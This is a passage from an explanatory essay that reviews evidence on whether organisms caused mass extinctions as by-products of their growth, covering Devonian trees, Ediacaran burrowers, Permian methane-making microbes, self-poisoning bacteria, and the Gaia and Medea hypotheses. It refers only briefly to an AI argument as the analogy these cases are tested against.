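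The evidence comes from five sites in one region, and the Geological Society of America acknowledges that this limits what it can show about the world's oceans. Rocks from places that were then near the South Pole also contain phosphorus pulses, though perhaps not of the same age. When researchers scaled up the Greenland pulses to the whole world in an ocean model, the seas lost a great deal of oxygen, but that result depends on rivers elsewhere having carried similar amounts of phosphorus. Phosphorus stays in today's ocean for only 20,000 to 50,000 years, so a longer crisis would have needed repeated pulses or recycling of phosphorus from the seafloor mud.

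*The coupling of Phanerozoic continental weathering and marine phosphorus cycle* reports a model in which rivers delivered less phosphorus as forests spread. This conflicts with the idea that forests permanently fertilised the sea. It is easier to reconcile with short pulses of phosphorus, since many could occur during a long decline.

### How much did forests cool the planet?

Cooling, the other half of Algeo and Scheckler's account, has held up less well. The standard view was that forests cut carbon dioxide from about ten times today's level to near today's. Dahl and colleagues tested the higher figure using fossil lycophytes, relatives of modern clubmosses. Plants in air rich in carbon dioxide tend to have fewer pores in their leaves and a different mix of carbon isotopes, so the two together can be used to estimate the level of the gas. The researchers first tried the method on two living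 species grown in a Copenhagen greenhouse at about 448 parts per million, and got estimates of 407 and 545.

They then applied it to 66 fossils from nine places, dating from about 411 to 383 Ma. The results ranged from 525 to 715 parts per million, roughly two to two and a half times the pre-industrial level. With so little carbon dioxide in the air beforehand, the spread of forests could have removed at most a few hundred parts per million, and Dahl and colleagues conclude that forests had only a minor effect on climate. That may understate the effect, because temperature depends on the proportion of carbon dioxide removed. A fall from 600 to 300 parts per million would be a halving, and Lenton's team attributed 5 °C of cooling in the Ordovician to a halving. The finding rules out the tenfold fall in the standard account, but it is not evidence for or against roots having released phosphorus.

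Dahl and colleagues think that small, shallow-rooted plants with internal water vessels had already caused most of the cooling before forests existed. In their model, carbon dioxide falls from about 2,500 to 500 parts per million over some 30 million years during that time. They argue that thin soils lose nutrients easily, so the plants had to weather more rock to replace them. This conflicts with the liverwort work, which linked shallow growth to little weathering, but liverworts lack roots and water vessels and may be a poor guide to the plants that came next. If the model is right, plants' greatest effect on the air came mostly after the Ordovician extinction and well before the crisis at 372 Ma.

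### Other suspects in the Devonian

Most researchers agree that a lack of oxygen directly caused many of the deaths 372 million years ago. Their evidence is mud rich in organic matter, which settled in many parts of the world as marine species disappeared. They disagree about what removed the oxygen. Besides plants, the proposed causes include volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts, changes in sea level, mountain building and cooling. Several could have acted together. For example, Smart and colleagues suggest that eruptions added carbon dioxide to the air, and that the resulting warm, wet climate helped *Archaeopteris* to spread.

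Forest fires could also have fertilized the sea, since fire exposes soil and frees nutrients. *Massive wildfires followed oceanic anoxic events during the Late Devonian*, from April 2026, finds that fires increased only after the sea had lost its oxygen. The burial of dead algae probably left more oxygen in the air, which made fires burn more readily. So fires did not start the crisis, but roots could still have released nutrients before it.

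### Which is the better precedent?

Plants are a more credible cause of the Devonian extinctions than of the Ordovician one. Ordovician plants may have been too shallow-rooted to change the climate much, and volcanic rock can explain the cooling without them. By the Devonian, some plants had deep roots, and a physical record shows phosphorus leaving the land, including during one of the main extinctions. Even so, climate cycles seem to have set the timing of the pulses, and nobody knows how much of the sea's oxygen loss plants caused.

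Cold and low-oxygen water are both plausible causes of the Ordovician deaths, so even if plants caused the ice, it is hard to say how many deaths would trace back to them. The Devonian chain of causes is shorter, because the phosphorus that roots released would have led directly to the loss of oxygen. Both extinctions were large enough to count, and the Ordovician one was probably larger. Plants did not eat, infect or compete with the animals that died in either extinction, so any harm they did was a by-product.

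The Late Devonian is therefore the stronger example of by-product extinction, although plants only probably contributed and have not been proven to be the main cause. It also fits the AI argument better than the frozen Earth did, because trees did not depend on oxygen in seawater and could keep spreading while animals offshore suffocated.

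## Did early animals and methane-making microbes cause mass extinctions?

Early animals may have helped to wipe out the soft-bodied organisms that lived on the sea floor until about 539 Ma. Microbes may have worsened the largest known extinction, at the end of the Permian period about 252 Ma. Some researchers argue that burrowing animals were the main cause of the first extinction and that a microbe with a new way of making methane was the main cause of the second. Both ideas are disputed, and the most widely held explanation for the Permian extinction is volcanic eruptions in Siberia.

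### Two losses before the Cambrian

The oldest known communities of large, complex organisms, called the Ediacara biota, date from about 575 to 539 Ma, late in the Ediacaran period. Most of these organisms had no shells or other hard parts. *Charnia* looked like a fern frond and was fixed to the sea floor. *Dickinsonia* was a flat, ribbed oval that crept over mats of microbes and fed on them. Many of the Ediacara biota were probably early relatives of living animal groups, though few look like anything alive today.

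Evans, Tu and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental drivers of the first major animal extinction*, divide the fossils into three assemblages: the Avalon (about 575 to 560 million years ago), the White Sea (560 to 550) and the Nama (550 to 539). Diversity dropped at the end of the White Sea interval and again at the end of the Nama. Of 70 genera known from the White Sea assemblage, only 14 reappear in the Nama, a loss of 80%. Darroch, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Causes and consequences of end-Ediacaran extinction*, use their own count and find a loss of 74.1% in the first drop and 91% in the second.

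These percentages don't prove that either loss was a mass extinction. Most Ediacaran genera occur in only one assemblage, and each assemblage spans roughly 10 to 15 million years. If White Sea genera had died out one by one throughout that time, a simple count would still record them all as lost at the end. Later extinctions that are better dated took around 100,000 years. In their 2023 review, Darroch and colleagues accept that the Ediacaran losses were global, but say that nobody has yet shown that they were fast or calculated reliable extinction rates.

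Fossils from Inner Meadow, Newfoundland, suggest that the first loss was worse than it had seemed. McIlroy and colleagues (2026), in *Ediacaran endlings from the Avalon Assemblage*, report that these Avalon-type fossils date from 550.78 ± 0.6 Ma, making them 13 million years younger than similar fossils nearby. The Avalon organisms therefore lived at the same time as the White Sea ones, in different habitats, and the crisis at 550 Ma affected both.

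*New Discovery of Younger Ediacaran Biota* (Giles, 2026) now puts the loss at about 80% of all known large organisms. Evans and colleagues reached the same figure but counted only White Sea genera. McIlroy adds that hardly any of the earlier organisms had died out before the crisis, which makes the loss harder to explain as the end of a long decline. But the uncertainty in the Inner Meadow date is several times longer than 100,000 years, so the date can't show that the loss was sudden.

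Other fossil finds could lower the estimated number of extinctions. In *Possible dickinsoniomorphs from the latest Ediacaran Nama Group, southern Namibia*, Gibson, Davies and colleagues (2026) report possible relatives of *Dickinsonia* from after the crisis that was thought to have wiped out the group.

### How animals could have remade the sea floor

One explanation for the losses is "biotic replacement", in which newer kinds of animals displaced the Ediacara organisms. Mats of microbes covered much of the Ediacaran sea floor, and many organisms fed on them or lived attached to them. Burrowing animals break up such mats. Some only stir the mud, with little wider effect if their burrows are shallow. Others flush seawater through their burrows, which carries oxygen into the mud and changes the amount of food and the kinds of dissolved substances available there. Biologists call organisms that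 alter their environment like this ecosystem engineers. The trees that may have starved the Devonian sea of oxygen are another example.

*Biotic replacement and mass extinction of the Ediacara biota* (Darroch, Sperling and colleagues, 2015) was the first quantitative test of this idea. If animals gradually displaced the Ediacara organisms, the last Ediacara communities should have had few species even before they disappeared. The team studied some of the youngest Ediacaran rocks, at Farm Swartpunt in southern Namibia, and found significantly fewer genera than at older sites, even after allowing for differences in sampling and preservation. The rocks' chemistry showed that the water had contained oxygen and had not been cut off from the open sea, so lack of oxygen and excess salt were unlikely causes of the low diversity.

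The result fits biotic replacement but doesn't show that animals caused the decline. It comes from one site, and Darroch and colleagues say that researchers need to study others. The crisis at 550 Ma had also removed most genera before the Swartpunt organisms lived. A community that never recovered from that crisis would have low diversity too, whatever caused the crisis.

### Burrowers or a lack of oxygen?

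Evans and colleagues tested whether biotic replacement explains the loss at 550 Ma by comparing the organisms that died out with those that survived. If burrowers caused the loss, they should have done the most harm to organisms with particular ways of life, especially those that were fixed in place and filtered food from the water. But losses were similar however the organisms fed or moved. The mats also persisted, and some of the fronds that probably relied on them survived almost to the start of the Cambrian.

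The timing is also a problem. At 550 Ma, animals left only simple horizontal trails, which would have disturbed the sea floor very little. The first burrows that moved much water through the mud date from between about 542.7 and 539.6 Ma, at least seven million years too late.

Survivors did differ from victims in shape. They tended to have a large surface area for their volume, which would have helped organisms without gills to absorb oxygen. For a ball of radius $r$ and for a thin sheet of thickness $w$, the ratios of surface to volume are

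$$\frac{3}{r} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2}{w}$$

A ball two centimetres across has 3 square centimetres of surface for each cubic centimetre of body, while a sheet two millimetres thick has 10. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest that a fall in the sea's oxygen killed most of the White Sea organisms. They leave the cause of the fall open.

There are also doubts about this. Some survivors, the erniettomorphs, seem to have lived partly buried in sediment, so less of their surface may have touched the water. The Avalon organisms, such as those from Newfoundland, were mostly fronds with a large surface area. If many of them also died out at 550 Ma, that shape may have offered less protection than the earlier comparison suggested.

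*Metacommunity analyses show an increase in ecological specialisation throughout the Ediacaran period* argues against a sudden environmental disaster 550 million years ago. According to the paper, such a disaster should have left mostly generalists, which can live in many settings, but the Nama communities were more specialised than the earlier ones. Evans and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from how widely the survivors were distributed, so the pattern of survival doesn't yet show what caused the extinction.

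Burrowers are a more plausible cause of the second loss, about 539 Ma. *Increase in metazoan ecosystem engineering prior to the Ediacaran–Cambrian boundary* reports that animals in Namibia increasingly disturbed the sea floor before the last Ediacara organisms disappeared. But a large shift in carbon isotopes also occurred near the boundary, which suggests a disturbance of the whole ocean. Volcanic activity along the edges of ancient North America may have caused it, although nobody has matched the dates closely enough to be sure.

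It isn't clear whether too little or too much oxygen would have been the danger at that point. *Uranium Isotope Evidence for Persistent Global Ocean Anoxia Across the Ediacaran–Cambrian Transition* explains that the spread of oxygen-free water could have killed organisms that needed oxygen. If the organisms alive then were instead suited to low oxygen, a rise in oxygen could have harmed them.

In their review, Darroch and colleagues propose that animals drove the first loss and volcanism the second, a model they call "highly speculative". The dates of the burrows fit the reverse order better, at least for damage to the sea floor. Competition between species could have begun earlier, but competition would be a different kind of precedent.

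### Habitat change, competition and predation

Biotic replacement combines several kinds of harm, and only one of them is a side effect. If burrowers destroyed the mats while looking for food, organisms that depended on the mats would have died as a side effect. If the newer animals ate the same food as the older ones, or took their space, the harm was direct competition rather than a side effect, because the newer animals grew by taking the food.

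Some late Ediacaran animals may have caught passing prey. Darroch and colleagues suggest that they could have eaten drifting larvae, leaving fewer young to settle and replace the adults. An extinction caused this way would fail the fourth test, that the harm was a by-product, even if the predators ate no adults.

In *New fossil evidence supports theory* (2016), Simon Darroch, who led both studies, calls humans the most powerful ecosystem engineers ever known and sees a "powerful analogy" with the end of the Ediacaran. For by-product extinction, the analogy depends on the hypothesis's least supported claim, that changes to the sea floor caused much of the extinction.

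The Ediacaran case is therefore weak on the first two tests. At 550 Ma, animals had barely begun to alter the sea floor. By 539 Ma they were altering it more, but nobody has shown that this killed the last Ediacara organisms. The case is stronger on the scale of the losses, since many genera disappeared both times, but only if those losses weren't spread over millions of years.

### A microbe with new genes

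Scientists dispute the cause of the end-Permian extinction but not its scale. It killed more than 90% of marine species and 75% of those on land, according to *Nickel isotopes link Siberian Traps aerosol particles to the end-Permian mass extinction*, and the worst of it took less than 20,000 years.

Rothman, Fournier and colleagues (2014), in *Methanogenic burst in the end-Permian carbon cycle*, proposed that a microbe called *Methanosarcina* set off the extinction. Where there is no oxygen, other microbes ferment dead matter and leave acetate, the substance that gives vinegar its acidity when combined with hydrogen. *Methanosarcina* splits it into methane and carbon dioxide:

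$$\mathrm{CH_3COOH \rightarrow CH_4 + CO_2}$$

An older group of microbes could already do this, but inefficiently. Cells power many reactions with a molecule called ATP, and the older method uses two ATP molecules to prepare each molecule of acetate. *Methanosarcina* needs only one, because an ancestor acquired two genes from a bacterium that breaks down plant fibre.

Rothman and colleagues suggest that the sea floor held a huge stock of undecayed organic matter at the time. With the new genes, *Methanosarcina* could turn it into methane much faster. The methane then reacted with oxygen and sulphate to form carbon dioxide, which left less oxygen in the sea and made the water more acidic. Heavily shelled animals suffered especially badly in the extinction, a pattern that NASA's *Microbial innovation causes the end Permian extinction* describes as consistent with acidification.

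### Three lines of evidence

The first line of evidence is a change in carbon isotopes at Meishan in China. Over about 100,000 years before the extinction, the share of heavy carbon in limestone fell, slowly at first and then much faster. Rothman and colleagues calculated how much light carbon must have entered the sea to produce this change. They found that the total grew faster than exponentially, and rocks in Austria gave a similar curve.

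They explained the curve with a model in which methane production feeds itself. If $A$ is the total methane made so far, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = (\beta_0 + \beta_1A)(k_0 + k_1A)$$

The first bracket is the rate at which each microbe makes methane, and the second is the number of microbes that the available habitat can support. Methane uses up oxygen and sulphate, which gives *Methanosarcina* more places to live. Warming and further evolution could also speed up each microbe's production. Close to a critical time $t_c$, the solution is approximately

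$$A = \frac{1}{\beta_1k_1(t_c-t)}$$

The total doubles whenever the time left until $t_c$ halves. Doubling takes 50,000 years if we start 100,000 years before $t_c$, but only 500 years if we start 1,000 years before. In the real world, growth would stop when the microbes ran short of organic matter or something else they needed.

According to Rothman and colleagues, eruptions should have produced a different curve. After a single enormous release of carbon dioxide, the sea would absorb the gas quickly at first and then more slowly. If many vents opened independently, the added carbon would increase at a roughly constant rate.

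That argument assumes that sediment at Meishan built up at a constant rate between the dated layers. If it built up more slowly near the extinction, a steady change could look like an accelerating one. The Austrian rocks make this less likely, although the team chose a build-up rate there that was within about a factor of two of an earlier estimate. Even if the acceleration was real, it shows only that some process was reinforcing itself, not which microbe was responsible.

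The second line of evidence is the age of the microbe that acquired the new genes. Using a molecular clock and genomes from 50 microbes, the researchers estimated that the ancestor of the *Methanosarcina* that grow well on acetate lived $240 \pm 41$ Ma. All the strains known to grow readily on acetate belong to one recent branch of the family tree, which fits a single transfer of genes. But the estimate runs from 281 to 199 Ma, a range about 4,000 times as long as the 20,000 years in which most of the species died. The microbe could have appeared at the time of the extinction, or tens of millions of years before or after it.

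The third is nickel, which all methane-making microbes need for their enzymes and which has probably been scarce in seawater for much of the past two billion years. At Meishan, nickel levels were at least twice as high before the isotope shift as after it, and up to seven times as high just before the steepest fall. Siberia has some of the world's largest nickel deposits, formed during the same volcanic episode, so the eruptions could have supplied nickel that helped the microbes grow. Rothman and colleagues add that later chemical changes in the mud might also have concentrated the nickel.

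### What the volcanoes explain

The eruptions that formed the Siberian Traps, a vast region of solidified lava, began about 300,000 years before the marine extinction, give or take 126,000 years. They could have killed through warming, acidic seawater, loss of oxygen or poisonous metals. The nickel is as much evidence for these eruptions as for the microbes. *Global nickel anomaly links Siberian Traps eruptions* attributes some of the light carbon to magma reacting with carbon-rich rock, and lists methane from microbes as a possible additional source.

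Volcanic heat might have released enough methane without microbes. *High temperature methane emissions from Large Igneous Provinces* proposes that the heat broke down oil trapped underground, and estimates that Siberia could have released more than 10,000 billion tonnes of methane. That much methane contains about 7,500 billion tonnes of carbon, which is within the 7,000 to 14,000 billion tonnes that Rothman and colleagues' explanation requires. We therefore can't tell from the amount of carbon whether it came from microbes or heated oil.

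The volcanic explanation has its own timing problem. The same paper notes that more than a third of the lava erupted after the extinction, and that all the magma that hardened underground also dates from after it. It suggests that carbon dioxide from the eruptions was therefore unlikely to have been the only cause, and that abnormal heating can begin before the main eruptions.

Others accept that microbes may have released the methane but doubt that a new gene transfer triggered the release. *Potential Role of Acetyl-CoA Synthetase (acs) and Malate Dehydrogenase (mae)* uses additional genomes to argue that microbes could have acquired or evolved the efficient pathway long before the extinction. In that case, an environmental change must have made them multiply, perhaps the release of metals when magma burned Siberian coal.

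Nickel may have mattered less than the hypothesis assumes. *Methanogens acquire and bioaccumulate nickel during reductive dissolution of nickelian pyrite* (Spietz, Payne and Boyd, 2023) found that one species of *Methanosarcina* can take up nickel at very low concentrations and extract it from minerals. A supply that is enough for a laboratory culture might still have limited growth across the whole sea floor, so the finding weakens the hypothesis without refuting it.

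Daniel Rothman has said that his team's case rests largely on the carbon isotopes. *Methane-producing microbes may be responsible for the largest mass extinction* (2014) reports his view that the combined evidence is strong and consistent but doesn't conclusively prove that the microbes were responsible.

### Poison from other bacteria

Bacteria could have made the extinction worse in another way. Where oxygen runs out, some bacteria use sulphate in its place to break down organic matter, and release hydrogen sulphide, the gas that smells of rotten eggs:

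$$\mathrm{SO_4^{2-} + 2CH_2O \rightarrow H_2S + 2HCO_3^-}$$

Hydrogen sulphide is poisonous to animals because it blocks the enzymes for the last step of respiration. Oxygen in surface water normally destroys the gas before much can escape. In 2005, Lee Kump, Alexander Pavlov and Michael Arthur proposed that when the deep sea lost its oxygen, large amounts of hydrogen sulphide could have reached the surface and the air. This would help explain deaths on land as well as in the sea.

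Rothman and colleagues mention the same possibility, since some microbes make sulphide when they consume methane. Their hypothesis works best if sulphate was scarce, because bacteria that use sulphate compete with *Methanosarcina* for food. But scarce sulphate would also have limited how much hydrogen sulphide those bacteria could make. Methane production and hydrogen sulphide poisoning could both have been important only if they happened in different places, or if sulphate was low enough to favour *Methanosarcina* but still high enough for bacteria to make a lot of hydrogen sulphide. Rothman and colleagues call these wider effects speculative.

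### Cause or amplifier?

Organisms can start a disaster or enlarge one that something else started. To see the difference, suppose that volcanoes do an amount of damage $P$, and that each unit of damage leads bacteria to cause a further $g$ units. If $g$ is below 1, the total is

$$P + gP + g^2P + \dots = \frac{P}{1-g}$$

With invented values of 100 for $P$ and 0.5 for $g$, the total damage is 200. The volcanoes would have caused half of it without the bacteria, which act as amplifiers and would have caused none on their own. If $g$ is 1 or more, even a small push can start damage that keeps growing until something runs out.

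The sulphide bacteria fit the first description, because they already existed and multiplied only when the sea lost oxygen. *Methanosarcina* would fit the second if Rothman and colleagues are right that new genes made its growth possible and volcanic nickel sustained it. If the genes were much older than the extinction, the microbe had carried them for a long time without causing a crisis, and the eruptions are more likely to have started this one.

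The end-Permian extinction therefore passes the first test, that organisms caused the change, only if the gene-transfer hypothesis is correct. Whether it passes the second is unclear, because loss of oxygen and acidic water probably caused many of the deaths, but how much microbes contributed to either is unknown. It easily passes the third, since most species died. It would also pass the fourth, because methane and hydrogen sulphide are waste products, and the microbes that released them did not feed on the animals they harmed.

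If *Methanosarcina* caused the end-Permian extinction, the extinction was like the Great Oxidation Event in reverse, with an anaerobe removing the oxygen that other organisms needed. Like the Devonian trees, the microbe could have kept spreading, because the loss of oxygen would have given it more places to live. But the best-supported explanation is that microbes made a volcanic disaster worse, so this extinction is poor evidence that a population's growth can cause a mass extinction by itself.

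## Do growing populations usually ruin the conditions for life?

Some growing populations ruin the conditions for life, but nobody knows what share do. In laboratory experiments, where volcanoes and shifting continents can't affect the result, some bacteria wiped themselves out with their own waste within a day. Other bacteria in the same experiments did no harm, and one improved its surroundings. Some scientists argue that life tends to keep the Earth habitable, and others argue that it tends to do the opposite.

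### Bacteria that die of their own waste

In *Ecological suicide in microbes*, Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018) grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in a liquid containing 1% glucose. As the bacteria multiplied, they released acids that lowered the pH from 7, which is neutral, to about 4, making the liquid about 1,000 times as acidic. This species can't survive in such acid, so the population went straight from growing to dying. After 24 hours the researchers found no living cells, an outcome they call ecological suicide.

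To check that the acid was responsible, the researchers added phosphate, a buffer that neutralizes acid. With 10 millimoles of phosphate per litre, all the bacteria died. With 14 they died more slowly, and with 100 they survived. At 26, a population that started dense died within a day, while one that started sparse grew. When the researchers moved a hundredth of the culture into fresh liquid every day at this concentration, the population swung up and down, because a crowded day left few survivors to start the next.

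Slowing the bacteria's growth could save them. They survived when they had less sugar, or when the researchers added moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt, which people normally use to kill or hold back bacteria. High doses killed them directly.

This is more extreme than the overshoot in Frank and Sullivan's work, in which a population outgrows its resources and then shrinks. After an ordinary overshoot, some individuals remain and the population can recover. Here, the acid left the liquid unable to support any bacteria.

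To find out how common this is, Ratzke and colleagues grew 119 strains of soil bacteria and picked out the ones that changed the pH most, in either direction. Their chart shows results for 21 strains:

| Effect of the strain's own pH change | Strains |
|---|---|
| Died out with little buffer, grew with more | 5 |
| Grew more slowly with little buffer | 4 |
| Little or no effect | 11 |
| Grew better with little buffer | 1 |

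About a quarter of these strains killed themselves, but the team tested only the strongest pH changers, so that share doesn't apply to soil bacteria in general. If none of the other 98 strains kill themselves, the share would be 5 in 119, or about 4%. The sample was also narrow. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* (Ratzke and Gore, 2018) describes collecting 119 strains, apparently the same ones, from a single grain of soil weighing about a milligram.

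The laboratory conditions resembled natural ones in some ways. Soil can contain as much carbohydrate as the liquid did, and the soil tested was slightly less buffered. But a well-shaken vessel exposes every cell to the same acid, whereas soil has many separate pockets and many species living side by side. Ratzke and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether ecological suicide happens in nature.

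### When the waste kills a neighbour

For the AI argument, by-product extinction must involve a population that harms others. Ratzke and Gore also produced this in the laboratory. *Pseudomonas veronii* splits urea into ammonia, which makes its surroundings alkaline, although it grows better in mild acid. When the researchers grew it with *Lactobacillus plantarum*, which can't tolerate alkaline conditions, both species died. With extra buffer, *Pseudomonas* survived but still displaced *Lactobacillus*.

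Another pair of species is closer to the oxygen case, because each thrives in the conditions it creates. *Lactobacillus* makes its surroundings acidic, while *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes* makes them alkaline. Whichever species was more abundant at the start drove the other extinct. The two coexisted when grown without the glucose and urea they used to change the pH, which suggests that the pH change caused the extinctions.

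Neighbouring species can also keep a population's waste from killing it. Under the right conditions, acid from *Serratia marcescens* offset the alkali from *Pseudomonas*, so both survived. *Two-tiered mutualism improves survival and competitiveness of cross-feeding soil bacteria* reports a similar effect. Alone, a soil *Bacillus* lowered the pH from 7.0 to 4.1, and nearly all of it died within two days. When it grew with a species of *Delftia*, the pH stayed at about 7.9 and the *Bacillus* survived.

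### Why natural selection allows it

Evolution has not removed bacteria that kill themselves with acid because selection works on differences between individuals, and all the cells in a flask share the acid equally. In a flask of a billion cells, one that holds back reduces the acid by about a billionth but gives up all the extra growth it would have had.

Suppose that a fast strain doubles every 60 minutes, a slow one doubles every 75, and they start in equal numbers. After ten hours the fast strain has multiplied 1,024 times and the slow one 256 times, so four in five cells belong to the fast strain. If the acid then becomes lethal, it kills both. Growing slowly would have helped the slow strain only if it had lived apart from the fast one. The delay before the acid does harm makes matters worse, because the fast strain has already taken over by then.

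*Schrodinger's cat versus Darwin* (2009) quotes the general rule that selection favours a trait that gives its carriers a reproductive advantage, "whether it improves or degrades the environment". In *Consumed to death*, Ratzke and Denk, two of the experimenters, compare the bacteria to people who pollute for a short-term benefit. They offer this as a likely explanation, but their experiments didn't test it.

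Selection sometimes produces safeguards. Ratzke and colleagues mention several species of *Burkholderia* that detect crowding through chemical signals and change their metabolism before they poison themselves. Mutants that lack the signals die. Such safeguards could evolve if bacteria live in many separate groups, since the groups that crash leave no descendants. This process does not protect other species. When waste harms only outsiders, as oxygen harmed anaerobes, selection does not act against the population that releases it.

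### Gaia and Medea

All life on a planet shares one atmosphere, so it is in some ways like a population in a single flask. Lovelock and Margulis (1974), in *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere*, nevertheless argued that living things keep the Earth suitable for life, an idea they called the Gaia hypothesis. In their account, the biosphere acts as a control system that regulates the air's composition, the acidity of the surface and perhaps the climate.

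Lovelock and Margulis's main evidence was that the Earth had remained habitable even though the Sun had brightened by at least 30% since life began. They also noted that oxygen and methane can exist together in the air in today's amounts only because organisms keep replacing them. They acknowledged that "blind chance" might have kept the planet habitable, but thought control by life was a better explanation.

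In *The Medea Hypothesis* (2009), the palaeontologist Peter Ward takes the opposite view. He argues that the capacity to evolve, which makes individual lineages successful, also makes life as a whole self-destructive. He named the hypothesis after the mother in Greek myth who killed her children. In a University of Washington article, he says that as life evolves there are "unintended, often negative, consequences". According to the publisher's summary, Ward shows that life caused every mass extinction but one.

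Ward blames most of these extinctions on bacteria that release hydrogen sulphide, which Kump and his colleagues had already linked to the end-Permian extinction. He argues that warming evens out the temperature between the poles and the tropics, so the water stops mixing and the deep ocean loses its oxygen. The hydrogen sulphide then poisons animals and damages the ozone layer. But Scientific American's *Paleontologist Peter Ward's "Medea hypothesis"* reports that he attributes the initial warming to carbon dioxide from volcanoes, so in his account the bacteria amplify the damage rather than start it.

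### Daisyworld

An early objection to the Gaia hypothesis was that organisms can't plan ahead, so they couldn't regulate a planet. Lovelock invented the Daisyworld model to show that regulation needs no foresight (Wood, Ackland and colleagues, 2008, *Daisyworld*). Watson and Lovelock (1983, *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*) described the model in full and warned that it represents an imaginary world, not the Earth.

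Daisyworld is a grey planet with two kinds of daisy. The black ones absorb more sunlight than bare ground and the white ones reflect more, so black daisies are always warmer than white. Both grow at a rate $\beta$ that depends on their own temperature $T$ in degrees Celsius:

$$\beta = 1 - 0.003265\,(22.5 - T)^2$$

The daisies grow fastest at 22.5 °C and stop growing at 5 °C and 40 °C. When the sun is dim, black daisies do better because they are warmer, and they warm the planet as they spread. As the sun brightens, white daisies start to do better, and they cool the planet as they spread.

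Black and white daisies have the same death rate, so if neither colour is spreading or shrinking, both must also have the same growth rate. The growth curve is symmetrical around 22.5 °C, so two daisies at different temperatures can grow equally fast only if one is as far above 22.5 °C as the other is below it. With Watson and Lovelock's values, the black daisies settle at 27.5 °C and the white ones at 17.5 °C. While both colours survive, a brighter sun changes how much ground each covers but leaves these temperatures the same.

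At that balance, each kind of daisy slightly worsens its own conditions as it spreads. Black daisies are already too warm and would get warmer, while white daisies are already too cool and would get cooler. This keeps the planet stable because a daisy's effect on the temperature ends as soon as it dies, so the survivors recover. In the flask, the bacteria's acid stayed in the liquid after they died, so the damage built up until it killed everything. Oxygen on the early Earth was an intermediate case, since rocks and gases removed it, but only up to a limit.

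Watson and Lovelock also tried a version in which white clouds form above the black daisies, so that both colours cool the planet. The temperature stayed stable, but the white daisies died out because black ones do better in the cold. So even if Gaia is right that life as a whole regulates the planet's climate, one species can still drive another extinct by changing that climate.

### What a crisis does to the survivors

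Some of Gaia's defenders now treat mass extinctions as part of the theory. *What doesn't kill Gaia makes her stronger* (Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne, 2024) uses a simulation called the Tangled Nature Model. Each individual has a genome of 20 binary digits, and how well it reproduces depends on which other species are present. Copying errors create new species. Groups of species remain stable for long periods, until a new species disrupts them and the community rearranges or collapses. The modellers call these upheavals quakes.

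In 1,000 runs of the simulation, the environment's carrying capacity fell to a quarter of its original level after 10,000 generations, to represent something like a snowball Earth. This crisis lasted 10,000 generations, and the runs continued for 30,000 more after the capacity was restored. More of these runs ended in total extinction than runs without a crisis. But where life survived, its population at the end was larger on average than in the runs without a crisis.

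This happens because small populations fluctuate more. In the model, a species with 100 members typically varies by about 9% between generations, and one with 25 by about 18%. Larger swings can wipe out an important species or briefly let a newcomer in. The resulting quake may lead to a better-adapted community, which tends to last, or a worse one, which is more likely to die out. When the modellers split life among four refuges and made the crisis four times as severe, both the risk of extinction and the benefit to survivors increased.

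That benefit doesn't make a crisis good on balance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 worlds survive if there is no crisis, with an average of 1,000 inhabitants each, and 700 survive if there is one, with an average of 1,050. The crisis leaves surviving worlds with 5% more inhabitants on average, but counting dead worlds as zero, the average across all 1,000 worlds drops from 900 to 735. Arthur and colleagues make the same point without numbers, describing a crisis as both an opportunity and a risk.

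Their crisis also comes from outside, so it tests how life copes with a shock and gives no estimate of how often growing populations cause one. *Robustness of Gaian Feedbacks to Climate Perturbations* (2019) also imposed shocks from outside, using another simulation, ExoGaia, in which randomly mutating life interacts with its planet's climate. It found that life survived larger changes when they came gradually.

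### The case against both views

In *The Gaia Hypothesis*, Kirchner (2003) accepts that life strongly affects the Earth but doubts that life generally stabilises it. He cites an estimate that living things respond to any warming by adding a further 8 to 44% of it. Because the added warming triggers more in turn, this feedback alone would enlarge the initial warming by about 9 to 79%. He also notes that carbon dioxide in the air had risen by about 35% since pre-industrial times, while plants and soils had increased their uptake by only about 2%, which is weak regulation of a gas that plants depend on.

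Kirchner also sees a logical conflict between two of Gaia's claims, that life improves its environment and that life keeps it stable. If organisms improve their surroundings for themselves, better conditions support more organisms, which improve conditions further in a runaway process. Daisyworld avoids this conflict only because the daisies stop improving their conditions once the temperature passes the level that suits them best.

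Geologists have also weakened the original evidence for the Gaia hypothesis. Lovelock and Margulis wrote that the oceans had never frozen in the past 3.5 billion years, but geologists have since found signs of glaciers near the equator. Kirchner records that Lovelock later said the first version of the hypothesis was wrong and replaced it with the idea that regulation emerges as life and the planet evolve together.

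The Medea hypothesis doesn't easily explain cases in which life helps itself survive. *A Biotic Habitable Zone* (2023) reports more ExoGaia simulations, in which the same feedbacks could either keep a planet habitable or ruin it. Where conditions were ideal from the start, life tended to degrade them, though microbes that could adapt to the cold sometimes survived and kept the planet habitable. On most of the simulated planets, life lasted only if it quickly began to regulate conditions that would otherwise have become hostile. The paper concludes that life can't be inherently self-destructive. That conclusion holds for the simulated planets, but it is unknown whether real planets behave the same way.

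*A Gaian Habitable Zone* (2023) defends the Gaia hypothesis but lists the times when life made the Earth hostile among the main criticisms of it. Supporters and critics can both accept that the rise of oxygen harmed anaerobes and later made animals possible. They disagree about whether the harm or the benefit is more typical.

### What survivors can't see

Life's survival for billions of years is weaker evidence against the Medea hypothesis than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if life had destroyed itself completely. Overlooking this is survivor bias, the error of judging a risk only from the cases that survived it. Observers on Earth can find severe extinctions in the planet's record, but they could never find a total one.

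To see how much this could hide, let $q$ be the chance that a crisis ends all life on a planet, and suppose that each planet goes through five crises. The share of planets that still have life afterwards is

$$(1-q)^5$$

About 59% of planets survive if $q$ is 10%, but only about 3% do if $q$ is 50%. In both cases, observers on any surviving planet would look back on five crises and no total extinction, so they can't tell from their own survival which value of $q$ is right.

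The same reasoning could explain Gaia without any regulation. Perhaps most living planets die, and we live on one that happened to stay habitable. *Selection Principles for Gaia* (2019) describes some accounts of Gaia as an observer effect of this kind. Richard Dawkins argued in 1982 that natural selection could produce Gaia only if there were a "Universe full of dead planets", a remark that *Gaia as Solaris* (2022) discusses.

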